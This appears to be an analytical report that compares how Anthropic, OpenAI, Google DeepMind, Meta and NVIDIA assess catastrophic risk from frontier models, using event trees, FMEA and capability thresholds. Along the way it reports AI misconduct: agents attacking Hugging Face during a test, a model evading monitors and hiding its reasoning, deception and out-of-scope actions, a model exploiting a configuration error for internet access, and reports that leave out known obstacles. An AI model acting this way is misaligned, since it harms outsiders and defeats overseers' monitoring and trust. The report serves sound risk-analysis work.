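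The expert scoring follows a clearer procedure than informal consultation, because Anthropic defined each score in advance and published the individual ratings. A 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, which is close to the CB-2 threshold. No expert has given any model a 4. However, two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The 0 might reflect a harder scenario, a stricter reading of the scale or a real weakness in the model. Anthropic does not describe a second round in which the experts could have compared their reasons, as they would in a Delphi study or under the IDEA protocol.

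The tabletop exercise had five teams, two with plant disease specialists and three with general microbiologists, which was too few to support firm conclusions. Even if the specialist teams had come first and second, there would be a one in ten probability of that happening by chance. The specialists did slightly better overall, but one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organiser that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise for this task. That is worrying for CB-2, though matching an ordinary specialist on a defensive problem is much easier than replacing one of the few people who could design a weapon.

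All five teams had the model, so the exercise had no comparison group and could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants believed they could not have completed the task without the model.

The Mythos 5.2 exercises also relied on such judgements, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Fifteen eight-hour days is 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed. But no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Estimates of what people could have done without the model deserve caution, given how far virologists overestimated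 AI's help to novices in the Active Site trial.

Anthropic runs uplift trials, but may omit them for models that are not at the frontier. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked as reasons for its strong biological safeguards.

Anthropic can move from evidence to safeguards without estimating a probability. It finds it hard to be certain whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its more capable models as if they have. It then applies real-time conversation filters, controls on who may bypass those filters, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still added restrictions on access to some advanced biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This precaution is sensible when nobody can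 estimate the likelihood well, and it shows that the assessment affected a decision about release.

The remaining risk then depends on whether the safeguards work. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed the filters among its protections. In August, it disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges, and downgraded the February verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

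Contractors are presumably easier to identify than members of the public, so the added risk may have been modest. But FMEA should catch this kind of error, since the team would have to consider how the filter could be missing for each group of users and how anyone would find out.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above the threshold. He describes Anthropic's approach as collecting a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". This is harsh, because the process has written rubrics, but they cover individual scores and do not specify how to combine those scores into a verdict.

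### METR's reviews and the disputed threshold

GovAI welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The main remedy for this is outside review. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power since April 2026 to request reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

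Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarised the outcome as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

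METR had been more critical earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

The sharpest disagreement was over automated research, the danger that AI speeds up AI development so much that people can no longer manage it. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. METR argued in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public report, which METR (2026) covered in an updated review. METR's complaint was about validation in the IEC sense, since the rating might have been right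 even though the argument did not establish it.

METR had much better access for the August report, including a private version of it and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

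The threshold is reached when AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic concluded in August that it had not reached this point, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and added that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's conclusion in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

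If the central estimate is used, Anthropic is right that the threshold has not been crossed, because 1.9 is below 2. A safety margin of just over 5% would reverse that conclusion. When in similar doubt in biology, Anthropic treats a model as though it has crossed CB-1, but it has treated the threshold for automated research as not yet crossed. One possible reason is that the company already has filters for models that might help make a weapon, whereas the obvious response to dangerously fast research is to slow it down.

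## Capability threshold assessments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more heavily on capability thresholds than Anthropic, which adds a long written argument about risk to its own. Both companies work out in advance how a model could contribute to severe harm and what capabilities it would need to do so, then test new models for those capabilities. The method is quick, and in 2026 it helped to delay the release of a model. But neither company has published an estimate of how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place.

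### From threat model to test

Suppose a developer worries about attacks on power grids. Its specialists describe a likely attacker and the steps of the attack, and conclude that such attackers mostly fail because they cannot find unknown flaws in control software. The developer sets its threshold at the ability to find those flaws unaided and picks tests for it. It then only has to run those tests on each later model. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release.

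Capability threshold assessments keep two parts of a classical analysis, the scenario and the critical event, but leave out the likelihood of the other steps. In a hypothetical example, a model raises the chance of finding a flaw from 1% to 50%, and the attack requires two further steps. If those steps succeed 10% and 20% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1% of attempts. If they each succeed only 1% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.005% of attempts. The model has crossed the same threshold in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 200.

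METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including tests designed not to underestimate a model, set times for testing, and conditions for halting development. Good tests matter more in a capability threshold assessment than in a full risk model, because the stronger safeguards may never apply if the tests underestimate a model's abilities.

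### OpenAI's criteria and levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to a threat model and measurable thresholds for each area of risk it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. For harm to count as severe under the framework, it must kill or gravely injure people in the thousands or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

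Requiring a risk to be measurable may exclude dangers that are just as serious but that nobody can yet test for. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists some of these as "research categories", which have no thresholds yet. They include nuclear and radiological risks, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and the undermining of safeguards. The update also moves persuasion out of the framework. The EU Code requires signatories to assess both nuclear risks and harmful manipulation, so the Preparedness Framework alone cannot satisfy the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal requirements, acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

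The tracked areas have two levels, paraphrased below.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps novices create known threats | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
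| AI self-improvement | has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | automates AI research fully, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

None of these cells contains a likelihood of harm. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also pointed out that the framework gives no details of the tests and does not specify the response to the Critical level. The lack of a specified response became urgent in August 2026.

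### Pathways and safeguards for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity. The card's account of safeguards publicly summarizes an internal report that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used in recommending release.

OpenAI's threat models are more specific than its table of levels. For cyber risk, OpenAI prioritizes three pathways: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It says the likely attackers (mid-tier states, cyber terrorists and criminal groups) currently lack the skills, staff, hardware or money. GPT-5.6 is good at long searches for flaws, but OpenAI judged that this does not necessarily remove those bottlenecks when the target is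 well defended. For biology, OpenAI and outside experts built a "weaponization lifecycle" showing how someone might obtain or modify a respiratory virus.

According to the card, severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with safeguards placed along it. That is how an event tree works, and the card even supplies some of the numbers that a tree would need. In biology, Sol answered safely in 94.3% of severe test cases without other safeguards, and the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk cases. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

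0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.3%

If the model's training also fails in every case that the monitor misses, the figure is 5.2%, about 17 times as high. The rates come from different and deliberately hard test sets, so neither figure describes real use. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to "decorrelate" them. This is the right precaution, and few developers mention the problem, but the card does not report how often both layers fail on the same request.

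In cybersecurity, the monitor caught only 80.6% of harmful exchanges. OpenAI argues that a single failure matters less there because a useful attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each harmful exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, ten in a row would get through about once in 13 million tries. But this calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many requests without redesign, because an attacker who gets through once may get through every time.

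OpenAI therefore spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for such tricks, and tested the best one on a set of software vulnerability tasks. Without safeguards, the attack solved 83.0% of the tasks. With the original safeguards it solved 10.0%, and after further work on them it solved none. This is better evidence about dependence than the multiplication above, since one attack had to beat every safeguard over hundreds of steps, but the result covers only that attack. OpenAI accepts in the card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and does not estimate how likely a capable gang is to find one.

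OpenAI estimates frequencies for less serious harms. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations with Sol generating the last answer, and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. In a similar replay with GPT-5.5, the forecast for the median category was within a factor of 1.2 of the model's actual rate. For an attack on the banking system, where there are no observed rates to check a forecast against, OpenAI states only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

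### The worst case for an open-weight model

Monitoring and account bans do not help once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can run the model privately and retrain it. OpenAI faced this problem before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI imitated a well-resourced attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on biology tasks with web browsing, and on hacking exercises in a coding environment.

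The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High in both areas. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open models but did not substantially advance the state of the art. These findings contributed to the decision to release.

This design deals with residual risk by assuming that every safeguard has failed, so it requires no estimate of how well refusals work. It also compares the model with what attackers already have, a comparison that AI 800-1 recommends and many threshold assessments omit. It bounds the model's ability but not the number of people who might use it. The bound also depends on how hard the team tried. A later attacker with better training methods could get more out of the same weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

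### Astra and the Critical level

The GPT-5.6 card's pathways to severe cyber harm focus on human attackers. The same month, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 for misaligned behaviour, and its framework already had safeguards for some internal use, but the listed pathways did not include a model attacking outsiders on its own during a test.

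OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in some training, a hold on the largest planned run, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity. It also said that OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting that framework.

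OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents strong evidence that Astra had reached the threshold. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 from more recent disclosures. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

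OpenAI named malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as two pathways to severe harm. On malicious use, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, it placed tempting targets around very hard tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and that it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers told it to. This is the main reason to distrust the zero result, because, as in Anthropic's argument, concealment could defeat both the alignment tests and the monitors. Six days after release,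 OpenAI amended the card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

### The tests that held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

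This is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release at OpenAI. The reported reason was how the model tended to behave, which the High and Critical capability thresholds do not measure. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached the Critical level and gone on sale.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training to release. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards, and stricter demands for evidence were slowing releases. A model and its safeguards must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught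 a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

Some of these controls come from conventional safety engineering. The Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output also stops if the Control Room becomes unavailable, a design engineers call fail-safe. OpenAI has not published an event tree for these controls, but the barriers (isolation, network limits, monitoring, the halt) could be its branch points, and teams of models that try to escape could supply evidence for the probabilities.

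OpenAI also appears to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a risk model. It publishes system cards when it releases models, so there is little public record of a model it withholds. It released GPT-6.2 instead on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that alignment results were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but that GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Without the shelved model's scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how much better GPT-6.2 did. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement, but doubts that the company's extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

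### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company looks for the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to harm by one of them. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind kept manipulation in its framework.

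Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to describing risk than OpenAI's does. A model reaches the first cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Read literally, this threshold requires estimating both probability and severity, because expected harm is one multiplied by the other. For example, a model that adds a 1% chance of an attack costing $10 billion adds $100 million in expected harm.

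In practice, the assessors rely on tests. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cyber tasks and none of 13 in a newer set. The model had passed an alert threshold, which the company sets lower to give early warning, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The alert is a sensible margin of safety. The score of 0 out of 13 is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that could solve a fifth of such tasks would fail all 13 about one time in 18. The report does not convert either score into expected harm.

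The six questions for developers' assessments give similar answers for both companies.

| Question | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway to harm? | yes, in outline | in outline, behind the thresholds |
| Branches? | several pathways, none drawn as a tree | no |
| Probabilities? | detection rates for safeguards, none for severe harm | test scores only |
| Experts by a stated procedure? | experts reviewed the scenarios; no formal elicitation of likelihoods | no formal elicitation of likelihoods |
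| Dependence between safeguards? | partly, through separate training and end-to-end attacks | no |
| Bears on release? | yes | yes, through levels fixed beforehand |

### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

Google DeepMind has done more detailed work outside its model reports. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. They used these to identify seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They split each chain into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, and asked at which stages a lack of skill, time or money holds attackers back and AI could reduce how much of these they need.

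A hypothetical attack illustrates why the bottleneck matters. It takes 200 hours, including 100 to write the malware and 10 to send it. If an AI cuts the writing time by 80%, the attack takes 120 hours, so a gang with fixed staff can carry out 67% more attacks. An 80% cut in the sending time leaves 192 hours and allows only 4% more attacks. A benchmark that tested both skills equally would not capture this difference.

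The team also assembled 50 challenges covering the whole chain. It concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough abilities, but Astra has since made that finding out of date. The team's criticism of existing tests has held up better. Those tests concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws, and neglected how attackers avoid detection and keep access once inside.

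An event tree would use the same stages but assign each a probability of success. Costs add up along a chain, whereas probabilities multiply, so the two methods can identify different stages as most important. A step that takes an hour and fails nine times in ten may add little to the total cost, but it cuts the overall chance of success by 90%. Cost is easier to measure in practice, because people can time the work with and without a model. An analyst would still need the other factors in SaferAI's formula to estimate risk. Judged by the six questions, the paper sets out pathways in detail, but it gives no probability of harm, does not examine how safeguards might fail together and does not determine whether a model is released. Its data also cover only the attempts that Google noticed.

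### Thresholds as a substitute for risk models

Developers have good reasons to use thresholds. OpenAI's framework describes them as something the company can measure to tell when a model becomes able to pose a serious risk. Testers can take these measurements before anyone has been hurt and repeat them on every model. With Astra, a few days of results led to a public warning and tighter controls, whereas a panel of human experts might have needed weeks just to agree on its inputs. A threshold is also harder to dispute than a forecast. An executive who wants to release a model can more easily dispute whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1% than whether a browser exploit works.

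That last advantage is only partly real. The exploit is a fact, but the Critical threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and someone has to decide how many that means. OpenAI took more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Benchmarks can also become too easy. Once Astra had scored 100%, the old test could not show how much more it was capable of.

The more basic objection is that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. Restricting Astra's advanced cyber functions to a few testers did not change the model's abilities, but the risk was surely different from what it would have been with those functions open to everyone. The risk would change again if software companies fixed their flaws faster, or if a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards. A capability threshold does not account for any of these changes. It can also miss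 harm that accumulates below it. OpenAI recognises one such case in the GPT-5.6 card, where it designs safeguards against small groups attacking many poorly defended targets, even though its catastrophic pathways involve much bigger operations.

Developers could answer that safeguards deal with the rest, so the threshold only has to determine when to apply them. This works well as long as the safeguards are easy to implement and nearly always sufficient. At the Critical level they are neither, and developers need to know how much risk remains, which another capability test cannot determine. I would keep thresholds as the trigger for a full risk model but stop using them in place of one.

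OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

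## Outcome-based and scoring frameworks at Meta, NVIDIA and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Three other developers have published frameworks that resemble classical safety engineering more than capability thresholds do. Meta starts from a catastrophe and works back to its causes, as an analyst does with a fault tree. NVIDIA multiplies scores for each hazard, as many teams do in FMEA. Shanghai AI Laboratory follows the same order of steps as ISO 31000. The resemblance is partly superficial, because Meta leaves out most of a fault tree's gates and all of its probabilities, and NVIDIA's severity score ignores how many people a hazard would hurt.

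### Meta's outcomes drawn as a fault tree

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, first published in February 2025, lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, keeps this structure. Meta chooses an outcome to prevent, looks for scenarios that might be sufficient to cause it, and then works out which capabilities would enable each scenario. Meta says it starts with outcomes because they change more slowly than models.

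Under Meta's framework, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Harms that build up gradually may not meet the last criterion, and Meta deals with them through other processes.

One outcome that appears in both editions is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. The 2026 text contains enough to sketch a fault tree:

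- **Top event:** people with low or moderate skill obtain such a weapon.
- **Scenario 1:** a small group becomes able to carry out complex chemical or biological work.
- **Scenario 2:** a small group becomes able to increase the impact of an otherwise weak attack.
- **Enabling capabilities:** graduate-level scientific knowledge, doctoral-level skill in the relevant specialty, clear explanation for non-experts, and knowledge of operational methods.

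An OR gate joins the two scenarios, because Meta's thresholds apply if a model contributes to any scenario. It is unclear which gate joins the enabling capabilities below them. Meta's glossary calls these capabilities "essential", which suggests an AND gate, but the table calls them examples, and doctoral-level skill would seem to include graduate-level knowledge. If a future model had an independent 50% chance of having each of the four capabilities, its chance of enabling the scenario would be about 6% (0.5^4) with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate.

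The tree also lacks the branches that don't involve AI, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Meta acknowledges that many elements of a pathway lie outside the model, and it withholds the detailed steps for security reasons. Security is a fair reason to leave those steps out of a public document, but it doesn't explain why Meta gives no probabilities. Probabilities for whole scenarios would reveal little to an attacker.

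Meta's reasoning about nuclear weapons resembles fault tree analysis. The company lists them as an emerging risk without a threshold because the main obstacle is access to materials, not expertise.

Meta's approach to loss of control is closer to a bow tie. It concentrates on two failures that many pathways to catastrophe share: people can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or can no longer monitor it in operation. Meta doesn't try to list every catastrophe that an uncontrolled AI could cause. Either failure could be the knot of a bow tie, with causes such as a model disabling its monitors on the left. Meta leaves out the right-hand side because it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This assumption is cautious, but it means the analysis can't show which later barriers would help.

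Whether starting from outcomes makes much difference is debatable. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that outcome-based thresholds link models to ultimate harms. It also finds that most biosafety thresholds in developers' frameworks are slight variations on whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain or use a biological threat. Meta's outcome for low-skill actors and OpenAI's High level both fit that description.

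### Wider thresholds and milder responses

In 2025, Meta's main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the resulting commitment "very high-level" and described the cyber outcomes as setting a very high bar. The main test in the 2026 edition of Meta's framework is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. More models should reach the high threshold under this wording.

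However, the consequences of reaching a threshold became milder. Meta changed its response to a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta must first reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", meaning the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Whether this is stricter than the 2025 edition depends almost entirely on how Meta judges its own safeguards.

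The 2026 edition is more precise about tests than about harm. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives a model simple hacking exercises and measures how often it solves each one at least once in ten tries. A model that stays below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower". This first filter is cautious, since a model that solves each exercise in only 13% of attempts would reach 75%:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

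Meta rates a model above the threshold as provisionally high risk until it has tested the model on realistic attacks. Meta says that completing one attack on a corporate-scale network without triggering standard alarms, for example, would confirm the rating.

The example limits for safeguards are looser. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could support work on biological weapons, Meta would require the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. Meta may tighten these limits for more capable models or riskier releases.

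### What Meta published about its 2026 models

For each major release, Meta promises a preparedness report containing the risk assessment, test results and reasons for deployment. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, was the first under the new framework.

| Area | Meta's rating | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | high before safeguards, moderate or lower after | 98.0% refusals on BioTIER |
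| Cybersecurity | moderate or lower | solved 65.4% of Cybench at the first attempt, but none of the ten scenarios in the harder CyScenarioBench |
| Loss of control | moderate or lower | 47.7% on a test of agentic misalignment, where lower is better |

In its assessment, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute materially to the company's biological and chemical scenarios, so it added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and longer-term monitoring before putting the model into Meta AI.

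Meta also tested bottlenecks separately, meaning the steps at which attackers tend to get stuck. This is about as close as Meta comes to measuring the branches of a tree. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the bottlenecks for chemical threats, 50.0 on those for biological threats and 92.0 on those for carrying out an operation. The best of three unnamed open-weight models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. On these tests, Muse Spark would have helped attackers more than the open-weight models mainly in chemistry. To turn the scores into a risk estimate, Meta would have to decide how the bottlenecks combine and how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

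The rating for loss of control rests on a narrower margin than the others. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the most misalignment it would accept on the relevant test, and Muse Spark scored 47.7%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%. Meta published the limit on 7 April and described its safety tests of Muse Spark the next day, so outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the limit before it knew the score. The limit is only illustrative, though, applies once a model reaches certain capabilities, and is one input to a broader judgement.

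The safeguards also look weaker under sustained attack. In a general test of disallowed requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time. This suggests that the 98% refusal rate for plain requests may not hold against a persistent attacker, although the test was not specific to weapons and so does not give a failure rate for the biological safeguards. In its summary of the risks, Meta gives no probability that refusals, misuse detection and monitoring would all fail together.

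Muse Spark's awareness of being tested could also make all three ratings less reliable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model showed more of this awareness than any other it had examined. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. The company accepts that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out that a model is sophisticated enough to make the whole assessment look credible.

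Two later assessments gave similar ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that coordinates several agents, and gives it the same ratings as the original. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, again rates the model's risk as high before mitigation and "moderate or lower" in every area afterwards. Because "moderate or lower" has no lower limit, the risk could have doubled or halved between April and July without changing the rating.

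Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the 12 October launch post for a more capable model series, reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes this to a stronger base model. Under its risk framework, Meta uses comparable earlier models to anticipate what a new one will do. If larger models generalise better than that comparison implies, the forecasts will tend to be too low, particularly for abilities that nobody trained or tested for.

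### NVIDIA's hazard score

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how NVIDIA would apply its existing risk process to a frontier model, although they say the company had none in development. NVIDIA first rates each model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings decides the model's category, from MR1 to MR5. Engineers document the results for MR1 and MR2 models, a business unit leader must approve an MR4 model, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve an MR5 model. A frontier model counts as MR5 because nobody can define everything it might do.

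A detailed assessment then scores each hazard with this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Part of the score | Factor | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | frequency | very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | duration | transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Severity | speed of onset | gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
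| Observability | detectability | easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent faults 2 |
| Observability | predictability | localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

NVIDIA's scoring is FMEA's severity, occurrence and detection in a different form, although Simkin and colleagues don't name the technique. It shares FMEA's weakness of doing arithmetic on ordinal grades. A more serious weakness is that it rates severity by how long the hazard lasts and how suddenly it begins, whereas an FMEA team rates it by how bad the effect is. NVIDIA's calculation therefore leaves out the number of people harmed.

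Two hazards with invented ratings show the effect. A chatbot that often gives the wrong opening hours for a shop has a high probability rating, and its effects are transient and instantaneous. An AI-assisted epidemic has a very low probability rating, and its effects are permanent and gradual. Both hazards are rated as hard to detect and random.

- wrong opening hours: 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 30
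- epidemic: 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 2) = 7.5

The opening hours score four times as high as the epidemic. Even if the epidemic got the worst rating on every factor except frequency, its score would be only 16. Simkin and colleagues consider relative scores more useful than exact ones, but the ranking is wrong in this example. The MR categories offer some protection, because an MR5 model needs committee approval regardless of its hazard scores.

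Much of the vocabulary in NVIDIA's framework comes from car safety, a field in which the company also sells products. Engineers must describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which a product is meant to work. They also follow a V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, they rate a hazard by the severity of injuries, exposure to the situation, and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. They then look up the combination of ratings in a table instead of multiplying them.

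NVIDIA made important changes to two of those three ratings. It removed injuries from the severity rating. Simkin and colleagues first describe the third rating as the ability to control or detect an event, but they score only whether people can detect and predict it. Detecting a hazard doesn't ensure control over it, since a driver who notices that the brakes have failed still can't stop the car.

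The document's only scored example is a template for a model that could spread disinformation. It gives an initial risk of 49 and a residual risk of 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of use and adding hidden watermarks. No combination of the published scales produces 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and one way to get from there to 5 is:

- before: 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48
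- after: 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5

Most of the reduction comes from the prompt filter, which has to lower the hazard's probability from high to very low. That alone would cut the score from 48 to 12. The template contains no evidence that a filter could achieve this, and Simkin and colleagues do not set a score above which NVIDIA would withhold a model.

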